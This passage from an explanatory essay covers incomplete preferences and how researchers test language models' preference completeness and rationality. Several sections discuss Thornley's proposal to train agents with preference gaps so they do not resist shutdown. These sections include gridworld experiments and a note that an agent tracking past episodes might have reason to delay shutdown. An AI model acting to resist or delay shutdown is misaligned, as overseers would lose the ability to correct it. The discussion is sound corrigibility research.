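2. No other surviving plan was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

After the graduate has swapped law for music, staying in music and moving to A⁻ both meet the first condition. But at the start, A excluded A⁻ and did not exclude music, so the second condition now excludes A⁻.

Assuming Suzumura consistency, Petersen proves that when no chance events are involved, an agent who follows the rule can reach exactly the outcomes that Strong Maximality permits at the start. She therefore never ends up with something worse than another outcome she could have had. With chance events, he proves that a plan is permissible at the start exactly when what remains of it is permissible later, if her preferences are stable and the probability of an event does not depend on what she plans to do after it. The condition about probabilities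 is unnecessary if she reasons backwards from the end. The rule's reference to earlier points matters when she reasons this way, because Petersen also shows that backward reasoning with ordinary Strong Maximality can miss a sure gain.

### Trammelling

An agent who follows this rule might gradually come to act as if she had no gaps. Petersen calls this trammelling, and says it occurs when repeated choice shrinks the set of options she may take. It matters to him because Thornley has proposed using gaps to build AI systems that do not resist being shut down.

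Petersen argues that there is no trammelling if the agent knows what choices lie ahead. His example is a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off towards the water. The rule limits where the mule may end up, but not how it chooses among those places.

Suppose the graduate turns down A⁺ for music, and the firm then unexpectedly offers her A. She must refuse, because she could have had A⁺. If this happens every time, she reliably chooses music over A although she cannot rank them. Petersen proves that this effect is limited. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can rank two options exactly when they are in the same class. Then, however many choices she makes, at least one option from each class stays permissible relative to the others.

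His limit does not apply to the graduate, however. She might prefer law to music at ten times the salary. She could then rank that law job against both A and music, but still not A against music, so her options do not fall into separate classes. Most everyday gaps seem to be like hers, in that a large enough improvement to one option would lead the person to prefer it.

Wentworth objects that the rule only moves the trammelling to the start, because the agent picks a plan and from then on acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replies that the plan does not settle what the agent would do in other situations. An agent that picks B from A, A⁺ and B might pick A⁺ from the same menu another time, and the small-improvement test would show that it is not indifferent between A⁺ and B. Petersen is right that the agent still has gaps, but Wentworth is concerned with what it does once it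 has a plan. Someone who wants a machine to stay neutral about being switched off needs an assurance about that too.

### Filling gaps by contract

Wentworth once argued that a group of traders could avoid exploitation without acting as a single utility maximiser. He and David Lorell now argue that agents with gaps in their preferences do better, by their own standards, if they make commitments that fill those gaps.

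In their example, they have to share a pizza, and each can veto any swap. They assign these utilities to the toppings:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. As a pair, they have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They could agree to drop both vetoes, but if offers to swap anchovy for pepperoni were much more common than offers to swap mushroom for anchovy, David would be worse off. So they let chance decide whether each gives up his veto, and choose the probabilities to keep the expected amount of anchovy the same.

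Suppose they start with mushroom on half of their evenings and anchovy on the other half. On 40% of the mushroom evenings someone offers anchovy, and on 80% of the anchovy evenings someone offers pepperoni. John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability one half. Each swap then happens on 20% of all evenings. They now eat mushroom on 30% of evenings instead of 50%, pepperoni on 20% instead of none, and anchovy still on 50%. John's expected utility rises from 1.5 to 1.7 and David's from 2 to 2.2.

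Wentworth and Lorell say that such a gain is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third. The small-improvement test is designed to detect this pattern. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only preferences without it are stable, and that a utility function can represent those preferences if we count any remaining gaps as ties.

They acknowledge that the argument is not fully rigorous and depends on several assumptions: John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, they agree about how likely each offer is, and they can make binding contracts without their negotiations breaking down. Critics add that contracts can be expensive, and that some swaps cannot be part of a chain because nobody can reverse them.

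Thornley's main reply is that the vetoes cause the loss, not the gaps. If John and David knew that accepting anchovy would lead to an offer of pepperoni, they could plan both swaps without a contract. He also shows that filling a gap need not help a short-sighted agent. Suppose such an agent must choose between A and B, and two situations are equally likely. In one, choosing B leads to an offer of A⁺. In the other, choosing A leads to an offer of B⁺. If the agent chooses A with probability p, it misses a gain with probability

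0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

Committing to A or to B changes only p, so it makes no difference. A commitment can reduce the agent's chance of missing out only if the agent thinks one situation is more likely than the other.

John and David both gain in the pizza example, since both prefer the new mixture of evenings. But they gain by adopting a better plan for trading, which they can do while still disagreeing about anchovy. If the offers changed, they would want a different plan. The contract therefore completes their preferences only on the choice reading and does not close the gap in their judgements.

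Thornley concedes that an agent with a gap between A and B has no obvious reason to keep the gap, because coming to prefer A would not lead it to do anything it now objects to. Gaps may therefore be unstable even if they are harmless.

### What protects the agent

Extendibility alone does not protect the graduate from a loss. Although she can complete her preferences about A, A⁻ and B in several ways, she may still swap A for B and then B for A⁻. Like Rabinowicz's agent, she would be acting on one completion for the first swap and another for the second. If she planned by a single completion throughout, she could not end up with something worse than an option she could have had, because every completion keeps her strict preferences.

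Her method of settling hard cases can even create a cycle that her preferences do not contain. *How vague can one be?* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2004) describes someone who judges options by fairness and turns to efficiency when fairness does not rank them. Suppose *a* is fairer than *c*, and fairness does not rank *b* against either. If *c* is more efficient than *b*, and *b* more efficient than *a*, she will choose *c* over *b*, *b* over *a*, and *a* over *c*. Her one judgement of fairness is easy to extend to a complete, coherent ranking, but a trader could still charge her for trading around the cycle.

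A rule of choice can therefore prevent the loss, but only if the agent's preferences are extendible. Petersen proves that if preferences are Suzumura consistent, an agent who follows Strong Maximality cannot be forced into a sure loss when there is no uncertainty, even if the agent does not look ahead. A forced loss would require the kind of cycle that left the tea drinker with nothing to choose, and Suzumura consistency rules out such cycles. When the options include lotteries, the preferences need a completion that also satisfies independence. The second graduate's judgements about the orchestra contained no cycle, but she might still pay a little on each of the 21 raffle tickets to get the option she preferred, and would end up with a lottery she could have had for nothing.

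The pizza eater has no gaps among her three toppings, so completeness without transitivity does not protect an agent either. Satisfying both axioms does have one practical advantage, because the agent need not remember what she has turned down. If she judges music at least as good as A, and A better than A⁻, she will prefer music to A⁻ and refuse the second swap without thinking about the first. An agent with gaps has to keep to a plan or remember her past options. This gives a forgetful agent a reason to fill some of her gaps, but it does not make the gaps irrational.

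## What have tests of learned systems' preferences found?

Since 2025, researchers have asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and some have concluded that the larger models' preferences are nearly complete. That conclusion depends on what they count as completeness. Three studies each measure it differently, and a model with gaps in its preferences could score well on all three measures.

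### Three measures of completeness

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and tested 18 open-weight models and five proprietary ones. Each question described two outcomes and told the model to reply with only "A" or "B". They usually gave a model each prompt ten times, and also swapped the order of the outcomes. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program picked the pairs whose answers would be most informative. As a proxy for completeness, they used the model's average confidence, which is high if it picks the same outcome nearly every time, whichever comes first. Larger models were more confident.

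In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested 12 models that were publicly available in June 2026, using 170 investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation. Each model had to continue the words "I choose Option" with a single token, the unit in which language models produce text. The completeness score is the probability that this token is one of the labels on the menu. Eleven models scored above 0.9, and the twelfth, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.758.

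Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, devised tests for all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. In the completeness test, a model sees each question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and may answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent". It passes if it chooses the same option both times. An answer such as "incomparable" counts as a failure. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did better than models that answered immediately.

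| Study | What earns a high score | How a model with gaps could earn one | How a model without gaps could miss one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Picking the same outcome nearly every time | By settling hard pairs with a fixed rule | By being indifferent between many outcomes |
| Buchanan and Foster | Answering with a label from the menu | By naming either label | By starting its answer with an asterisk |
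| Tak and colleagues | Picking the same option in both orders | By settling hard pairs with a fixed rule | By naming the first option whenever two are equal |

Suppose the graduate always picks law over music when forced to choose, because law comes first alphabetically. She would get a perfect score in all three studies even though she has no view about which career is better.

The asterisk is a real possibility because some models use such symbols to format their answers, so a score of 0.758 may reflect a formatting habit. Buchanan and Foster's measure shows whether a model answers the question, which is useful to someone who wants a usable answer, but it doesn't show whether the model can rank the portfolios.

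Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that confident choices might be arbitrary, so they also looked for cycles. If a model settled every pair by an independent coin toss and then stuck to the result, a quarter of all triples would form cycles. For the largest models the figure was below 1%. The researchers then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Their method gives every outcome *x* an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and predicts how often the model will pick *x* over *y*:

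P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The larger the model, the better such utilities predicted its choices.

This is substantial evidence of order in the answers, which supports transitivity on the choice reading of preference. It leaves completeness open on the judgement reading, because counting strict cycles cannot detect a gap. The graduate's choices between music and the two law jobs, for example, never form a strict cycle.

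### What a forced choice hides

A forced choice gives a model no way to report a gap in its preferences, so the model can only answer from habit or at random. The researcher will then record either a preference or a tie.

Mazeika and colleagues found that even the most capable models they tested sometimes gave the same letter when the two outcomes were swapped, and so chose a different outcome each time. On pairs where they had no firm preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". The researchers interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, and utilities fitted to the averaged answers better predicted choices that the researchers had held back from the fitting.

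Buchanan and Foster found the same habit when they offered each model the same portfolio under both labels, where indifference is the only sensible attitude. Nine of the twelve models gave one label, on average, more than 95% of the two labels' combined probability. So a model may well stick to one letter when two options are equal. It may also do so when it can't compare them, and averaging would again produce an even split.

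The fitted utilities don't settle the matter either, because they can represent a gap as noise. For example, law could have a utility of 0, law with the raise 0.1 and music 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for each law job and 1 for music. The formula then predicts that the graduate will almost always pick law with the raise over law without it, but will pick music over law, and law with the raise over music, only 52% of the time. Her answers would be nearly the same if she had a gap and chose at random when she couldn't decide.

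The formula no longer fits her choices if the music job can also come with a raise. It treats music's utility as so variable that it predicts she would choose the better-paid music job over the same job without the raise only about 53% of the time, when in fact she would choose it every time. A set of outcomes that included small improvements on both sides could therefore reveal a gap that 500 unrelated events would not.

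Buchanan and Foster's portfolios come closer to such a set, because return and risk vary in small steps. For the seven open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster could also read the probability of each answer directly, without asking repeatedly. A utility function with a single exchange rate between return and risk explained 89% to 98% of the variation in these models' log-odds. This result is hard to reconcile with wide gaps in preference, because a small improvement to one option should not change the odds when there is a gap between the two.

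The models differ widely in how strongly they respond to expected return. With the risk term held fixed, an extra percentage point of expected return multiplies the odds that Gemma 4 31B picks a portfolio by about 4.4. For Llama 3.1 8B the factor is 1.04, which moves an even split to 51%. An observer who saw only the answers could easily mistake such a small response for a gap in preference.

Portfolios are also relatively easy to compare because they are so alike. A model might trade return against risk at a steady rate but have no steady rate for trading literacy against longer life.

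Letting models answer "Indifferent" only partly helps to distinguish ties from gaps in preference. Tak and colleagues quote some of the reasoning that a small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote before answering. Asked to choose between $20 and $30, it wrote that an AI has no preferences and so it should answer "Indifferent", but then answered "B". Asked to choose between $105 tomorrow and $100 today, it wrote that it could not decide without knowing an interest rate, and answered "Indifferent". A researcher would have recorded this second answer as a tie, although the model gave it because it lacked information.

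Tak and colleagues conclude that models which answer without reasoning often fail even the basic requirements of rationality. Buchanan and Foster tested only such models and found few violations of transitivity, with scores from 0.857 to 1.000. The two results may be compatible because the studies treat order effects differently. Tak and colleagues count an answer that changes with the order of the options as a violation of completeness, while Buchanan and Foster ask in both orders and subtract the effect of position before they test transitivity.

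The continuity and independence tests in *Sparks of Rationality* provide less evidence about a model's own preferences, because the prompt tells the model to maximise its monetary gain. A good score therefore shows that the model can carry out an aim it has been given. The continuity test offers a choice between a sure $20 and a gamble that pays either $30 or $10, and raises the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. The model should switch from the sure sum to the gamble once. The independence test adds the same third prize to both options in a choice and checks whether the model's answer stays the same.

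In one experiment, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions without listing options, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. They then checked whether each model named the painting with the highest utility, as estimated from its earlier choices. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. The utilities therefore predict more than forced choices, though a sizeable share of the answers did not match them.

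### Several orderings instead of one

If a model has one ranking and makes random errors, its answers should still follow a pattern. Suppose it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. A is then further above C than B is, so it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. Writing p(A, B) for the probability of picking A over B, it says:

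If p(A, B) ≥ ½ and p(B, C) ≥ ½, then p(A, C) ≥ max(p(A, B), p(B, C)).

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested it on seven open-weight models. They set four tasks, each with 50 items and so 1,225 pairs:

- Which of two jokes is funnier?
- Which of two people should a runaway car sacrifice? (The cases come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars.)
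- Which of two American cities has more people?
- Which of two isotopes has the longer half-life?

The researchers gave the models every pair in both orders and in four wordings, labelling the options with random letters. To see how large the violations would be by chance, they fitted a single scale to each model's answers and generated 1,000 artificial sets of answers from it. The real answers violated the condition more than the artificial ones, even when the researchers compared only answers to the same wording in the same order. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

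Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering with random noise can account for the answers. That holds if the noise is the same for every item, but Mazeika and colleagues, whose approach they criticise, use a model in which it can vary. If A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1, this model predicts A over B 63% of the time, B over C almost always, and A over C only 75% of the time. These predictions violate strong stochastic transitivity even though the averages have a single ranking. The model could not produce GPT-OSS's cycle, however, because the outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time.

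The explanation that Chawla and colleagues prefer comes from the theory of voting. Three voters with perfectly consistent rankings can produce a cycle when we add up their votes:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Of the three rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, two put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. If a model picked one of these rankings at random for each question, it would choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A.

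Their statistical model works in this way, with up to five orderings. For each question it selects ordering *k* with probability πₖ. With probability αₖ it then tosses a fair coin, and otherwise it favours the item with the higher score θ in that ordering:

p(i, j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ))].

The fitted weights give an effective number of orderings, which is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 2 if two orderings have half each.

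| Model | Sacrifice | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

A model with more parameters usually fits the data used to build it better, so Chawla and colleagues held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the answers to those. In most cases the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single ordering. Its advantage was largest on half-lives and the sacrifice cases.

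The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. In trials on artificial data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but was less reliable with five, which makes the two highest figures less certain. Four of the 28 fits did not converge properly. The paper is also inconsistent about jokes. It reports several orderings for five of the seven models, but attributes the small gain in prediction on that task to the fits being close to a single ordering.

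Several orderings do not explain every violation either. In eight of the 28 cases, the fit found effectively one ordering, although the earlier test had detected violations there too. OLMo's answers about half-lives showed some of the worst violations, yet the fit put all the weight on one ordering. Such cases must have another cause, perhaps noise that varies between items or errors about particular pairs.

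### Gaps or switching?

A set of orderings resembles the multi-utility representation, in which an agent prefers one option to another only if every utility function in a set agrees. If we read the mixture this way, a model has a gap wherever its orderings conflict. These gaps would be very common, since two unrelated orderings agree on about half of all pairs, and five agree on only one pair in sixteen. Real orderings often resemble one another, so they would agree on more pairs than this.

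The alternative is that the model has no standing set of preferences and switches from one ranking to another. Forced choices can't distinguish these accounts, because an agent with a preference gap could answer by picking one of its orderings at random. If the agent were free to decline, one whose orderings conflict could say that it can't rank the two options, whereas one that switches would give a definite answer each time and might give the opposite answer a minute later.

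The factual tasks are evidence against reading every mixture of orderings as a set of preference gaps. Denver has a definite population, and on Chawla and colleagues' figures it is the 19th-largest American city. Two of DeepSeek's orderings, with weights of 29% and 12%, rank it third among the 50 cities, while the dominant one ranks it 41st. This disagreement doesn't make Denver's population incomparable with Detroit's. Chawla and colleagues call it structured confusion and reserve the idea of plural values for jokes and moral cases. But the same statistical pattern appears in both kinds of task, so it can't by itself show whether a model has conflicting values or is confused about facts.

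The moral cases do contain some hints of values. The answers of many human participants split into three orderings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, protects children and pregnant women, and the next, with 26%, protects doctors, executives and people who obey the crossing signal. Gemma 4's single ordering resembles the first. Gemma 3's two orderings match neither, and one of them saves pregnant women but sacrifices a child in a pushchair, which is difficult to see as part of a system of values.

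A model can also learn to randomise where people disagree. In another experiment, Mazeika and colleagues simulated six citizens for each question and trained a model to choose each outcome as often as the citizens voted for it. If the citizens split evenly, the training target was an even chance of either answer. This disagreement leaves the panel as a group with a gap in its preferences, where the trained model would choose at random.

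Switching matters in practice because it can lead an agent to make the swaps that trapped the graduate. If a model chose at random between the two rankings of Rabinowicz's agent each time it received an offer, it would make both swaps one time in four.

Chawla and colleagues may have discarded the best evidence of a gap in preference. They note that language models often refuse to choose, especially in hard ethical cases, or state that they are picking at random. They excluded any output that did not name one of the two labels. Random picks entered the data, but the statistical model treats them as fair coin tosses, as it would treat indifference.

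Newer models do not consistently have fewer orderings. Gemma 4, which is larger and more recent than Gemma 3, has fewer orderings on the sacrifice cases but more on jokes. Qwen 3.6 still has nearly three on the sacrifice cases. The most recent proprietary model with published scores in these studies is Claude 4.6 Sonnet, one of the twelve models Buchanan and Foster tested. It scored 0.964 on completeness and 1.000 on transitivity, but its preference between two portfolios often became stronger or weaker when they added a third that was worse than both. There is therefore little evidence about the strongest current systems.

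### Recognising a gap in someone else's preferences

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open-weight OSS-120B can recognise gaps in a person's stated preferences. They gave the models a list of somebody's comparisons and asked whether that person prefers one item to another. The experiment did not test the models' own preferences, but a model that can't recognise a gap in stated preferences would be unreliable when reporting gaps in its own.

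The list leaves a pair unranked if no chain of comparisons leads from either item to the other. Claude and Gemini tended to produce an answer even when there was no chain, either by rejecting the list as badly specified or by using makeshift rules, such as counting how many items each of the two beats. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B tended to stop searching for a chain too early, so they recognised unranked pairs but also called some pairs incomparable when a chain existed.

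All four models filled gaps in preference when they compared bundles of items. Suppose we know only how a person ranks ten dishes. That ranking doesn't settle whether she prefers a meal of her first and tenth choices to a meal of her second and third, because the first meal has both the best dish and the worst. The models almost always favoured the bundle with the best single item, even when it held only that item and the other bundle held 20. They seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption.

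When Hosseini and colleagues added the answer option "there is not enough information to decide", Gemini became better at detecting unranked pairs, but Claude started to choose that option even when the list determined the answer. Adding "I can't compare them" to a test of a model's own preferences would therefore make the results depend partly on how readily the model chooses that option.

### Agents trained to have gaps

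Training can instil preferences as well as reveal them. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two attitudes to risk, one almost risk-neutral and one more cautious, and the model's choices closely matched both targets. Both targets were complete preferences, whereas Thornley proposes training an agent to have preference gaps of a particular kind, so that it won't resist being shut down.

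He describes an agent's possible futures as trajectories, each lasting until shutdown. The agent should have preferences between trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths. It would then prefer earning more money before a shutdown on Friday to earning less, but would have no preference between a shutdown on Friday and one on Saturday, however much it earned in either case.

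Exact indifference between the two days would not be enough, because a little extra money on Saturday would make the agent prefer to last until then, and it might pay something to delay the shutdown. If the agent has a gap in its preferences instead, the extra money does not create a preference. Thornley adds a principle for uncertain prospects, under which the agent avoids an action that leaves it worse off at some trajectory lengths and better off at none. Resisting shutdown uses up resources, so it would leave the agent worse off at each length and would only raise the chance of a long trajectory, which the agent does not prefer. These gaps have to be far wider than the graduate's, which a large enough raise could overcome.

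Thornley and his colleagues devised a reward scheme to produce such an agent. The agent plays a series of short episodes and can't tell which one it is in. In each episode, it chooses how long the episode will last and collects coins. Its reward is the share it collects of the coins available for that length, and the scheme reduces this reward if the agent has often chosen that length before.

A simplified version shows why this favours random choice. Suppose there are two lengths and ten episodes, the agent always collects every available coin, and each earlier choice of a length multiplies the reward for choosing it again by 0.9. An agent that always chooses the same length earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹, or about 6.5. One that chooses between the lengths with equal probability each time earns about 8.0 on average. Collecting fewer coins would lower the reward at either length, so the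 best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as many coins as possible.

In 2024 the group tried the scheme in gridworlds, small boards where an agent moves one square at a time. The agent collects coins until it shuts down after a fixed number of moves, and it can press a button to delay the shutdown. The group scored agents on usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice between lengths, −Σ p log₂ p. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.72 if it chooses one 80% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Agents trained with the new scheme scored highly on both measures, while agents trained in the ordinary way collected the coins but nearly always chose the same length.

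### Does random choice show a gap?

A high neutrality score alone does not distinguish a gap from indifference, since an indifferent agent may also choose at random. We can apply the small-improvement test by adding a coin to the longer route and checking whether the agent still takes that route half the time.

Adding a coin to the longer route would probably not disturb the even split, because the reward depends on the share of available coins an agent collects, and collecting every coin on that route would earn no more than before. But each gridworld agent learned a policy for a single board. If we trained another agent on a board with the extra coin and it also chose at random, we would know how two agents choose on one board each, whereas the test concerns one agent's preferences across both boards. The test requires an agent that has learned to handle many boards, including pairs that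 differ only by a small improvement.

Even if an agent passes, we could still say that it has complete preferences over whole series of episodes and likes variety. The scheme rewards these series, and its rewards rank every series against every other. An agent that remembered its earlier choices could do better than a coin toss by alternating between the lengths, which earns about 8.2 in the simplified version. Thornley can reply that he only needs the agent not to give up anything to delay a shutdown within an episode. That is right if the agent treats episodes separately, but an agent that kept count of its past lengths might have a reason to delay the next shutdown.

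Language models present a further difficulty because the person running the model controls how random its answers are. Buchanan and Foster explain that a setting called temperature determines how much chance enters into the choice of each token. At a temperature near zero, the model gives whichever answer has the highest score, however small the lead. A model that splits its answers evenly at the usual temperature could therefore give the same answer every time at a temperature near zero, although nothing it has learned has changed. The frequencies of its answers are informative only if the temperature is stated.

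## How would a test of extendibility for a learned system work?

A tester can ask a language model only a finite number of questions, and the answers cover a small part of a large outcome space. The answers are coherently extendible if some complete and rational ranking fits them. The tester doesn't have to try every possible ranking. For choices, *Choice and Market Design* (2021) proves that if any ranking explains them, the preference relation they reveal also explains them, and every ranking that explains them extends that relation.

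Under the axioms of expected utility, the outcomes a tester leaves out can't cause a failure. Once a utility function fits the answers, we can give every other outcome any utility we like. Other axioms are less convenient. One is stationarity, which says that two streams of daily rewards keep their ranking if we put the same reward in front of both. In an example adapted from Caradonna and Chambers (2023), in *A Note on Invariant Extensions of Preorders*, the first day brings a fruit and every later day brings tea or coffee. Someone gives four answers:

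- An apple and then tea is better than a banana and then coffee.
- A banana and then tea is better than an apple and then coffee.
- A cherry and then coffee is better than a date and then tea.
- A date and then coffee is better than a cherry and then tea.

The answers contain no cycle, and no two of them violate stationarity. But a completion must compare endless tea with endless coffee. If coffee is at least as good, the first two answers produce a cycle: apple and coffee ≽ apple and tea ≻ banana and coffee ≽ banana and tea ≻ apple and coffee. If tea is at least as good, the last two answers produce a cycle too. So a tester has to look for a completion as well as for answers that break an axiom.

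### Three theorems as tests

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes evaluating language models with theorems that give the exact conditions under which a finite set of answers has a rational explanation. The tests are "label-free", meaning that nobody has to supply the right answers.

| Theorem | What the model supplies | What must exist | Measure of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Finetti | Probabilities of several events | One probability function that agrees with them all | The sure profit a bettor could make per pound staked |
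| Afriat | Purchases at various prices | One utility function that explains them all | 1 minus the "critical cost efficiency index" |
| Echenique and Saito | Purchases of bets on different events | One probability function and one utility function that together explain them | 1 minus a similar index, E |

Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 70% and no rain 50%. A bettor can charge the model 35p for a ticket that pays 50p if it rains, and 25p for a ticket that pays 50p if it stays dry. The bettor collects 60p and pays out 50p whatever the weather, making a profit of 10p. The total stake is £1, so the measure is 0.1. When there are many events, a linear programme finds the best set of bets.

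To illustrate Sydney Afriat's theorem, suppose the model has £12 to spend on fruit. When apples cost £1 and oranges £2, it buys two apples and five oranges. When the prices are swapped, it buys five apples and two oranges. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for £9. If more fruit is always better, no utility function explains both purchases. Afriat's condition has the same form as Suzumura consistency. It rules out any cycle of "bought this when it could afford that" in which at least one of the baskets passed over would have left money over.

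The efficiency index measures how serious the conflict is. A comparison counts only if the rejected basket cost less than a certain share of the budget, and the index is the largest share at which the conflict disappears. Here that share is 75%, so the violation is 0.25. The index can miss a violation if a rejected basket cost exactly the whole budget. Andrews proves that this has probability zero if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range and the model always spends its whole budget.

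The third test looks for conflicts between purchases and beliefs. Let each ticket pay £10, either if it rains or if it stays dry.

| Budget | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | The model buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| £14 | £2 | £1 | 5 rain, 4 dry |
| £3 | £1 | £1 | 1 rain, 2 dry |

If extra money is never worth more to a richer buyer, the first purchase makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, and the second only if rain is no more likely than dry weather. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito's condition detects this conflict. Afriat's test doesn't, because the first set of tickets would have cost £9 at the second prices and the model had only £3. Andrews's index E shrinks the larger payoff in each comparison until the conflict disappears. That happens when £50 shrinks to £40, so E is 0.8 and the violation is 0.2.

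Each theorem gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, so a model that passes can't fail any other test of the same standard on the same answers. But none of the three formats lets the model report a gap. De Finetti's test requires exact probabilities, and the other two count every purchase as a preference. A buyer with gaps may therefore fail Afriat's test even though its judgements have a completion.

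Andrews supplies proofs and a procedure but reports no experiment. The closest published results he describes concern Afriat's condition. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in four domains and found average efficiency above 0.997, higher than people achieved in comparable experiments. The tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets, which makes violations less likely. Andrews found no test of Echenique and Saito's condition on a language model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the domain, and advises using them to diagnose a system rather than as evidence that it has a stable utility function.

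### An illustrative protocol

A test of extendibility can keep Andrews's method and change the questions so that a model may decline to rank two options. The following protocol is an illustration, not an established procedure:

1. Choose few enough outcomes to ask about every pair, and include small improvements to some of them.
2. Allow four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they cannot be ranked.
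3. Ask about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, in several wordings. Keep the model's role, temperature and reasoning setting the same.
4. Decide beforehand how many of the 20 answers must agree to count as a judgement. Treat any other pair as a gap.
5. Check the judgements for cycles that contain a strict preference.
6. Ask about lotteries over the same outcomes, and check the whole list by linear programming.
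7. Report the share of pairs ranked and the smallest number of judgements that the model would have to withdraw.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used small improvements to an outcome to test whether a model ever became less likely to choose it as it got better. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each, making a "ladder" of seven steps. After checks by people and by GPT-5.5, they kept 100 ladders. They then compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each.

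When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97% of the time on average. But when they compared each step with an outside statement, the rate at which they chose the step never fell as the steps improved in only about 60% of ladders. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on had the highest score, 80%. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 41% to 59%, so a tester should keep that setting fixed.

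Ajayi and colleagues call these failures incoherence, but some may be gaps, because the models had to answer "A" or "B". A model that couldn't rank a ladder against a statement might pick the fourth step over the statement and the statement over the fifth, as the graduate might with music and the two law jobs. One stray answer in 20 can also make a choice rate fall. Gaps would also explain why scores were lowest on personal freedom and religion, where people disagree a lot, but only three ladders concerned personal freedom and only one concerned religion.

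Offering "cannot rank" as an option should help separate these cases. In a set of questions about ties, Hosseini and colleagues found that when they removed the option "uncertain", nearly all the "uncertain" responses became "yes" instead of splitting evenly between "yes" and "no".

The threshold in the fourth step determines how much noise is counted as preference. A model that picks one of two options at random will pick the same one at least 15 times in 20 on about 4% of pairs, and at least 18 times on about 0.04%. Over 435 pairs, the lower threshold would produce about 18 false judgements and the higher one would usually produce none, but the higher one also records some weak preferences as gaps. At a temperature near zero, repeating an identical question adds little information, so the variation has to come from the order of the options and the wording of the question.

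If rewording a problem changes a model's choice, Andrews would count a violation, while the protocol records a gap. His rule is better for a system that will act on each answer as it comes, since a buyer who changes its mind with the wording can lose money. To find out whether a system's settled judgements have a completion, the protocol's more lenient rule is better.

### Five grants

Suppose a foundation tests a model on five possible grants, and a judgement requires 18 matching answers out of 20. These answers are invented.

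| Pair | Most common answer | Recorded as |
|---|---|---|
| Reading lessons for 110 adults, lessons for 100 | 110 better (20) | strict preference |
| Bridge, lessons for 110 | bridge better (18) | strict preference |
| Lessons for 100, well | lessons better (19) | strict preference |
| Well, bridge | well better (20) | strict preference |
| Clinic, well | clinic better (19) | strict preference |
| Clinic, bridge | equally good (18) | indifference |
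| Clinic, lessons for 100 | cannot rank (20) | gap |
| Clinic, lessons for 110 | cannot rank (19) | gap |
| Lessons for 110, well | lessons better (12) | gap |
| Lessons for 100, bridge | bridge better (11) | gap |

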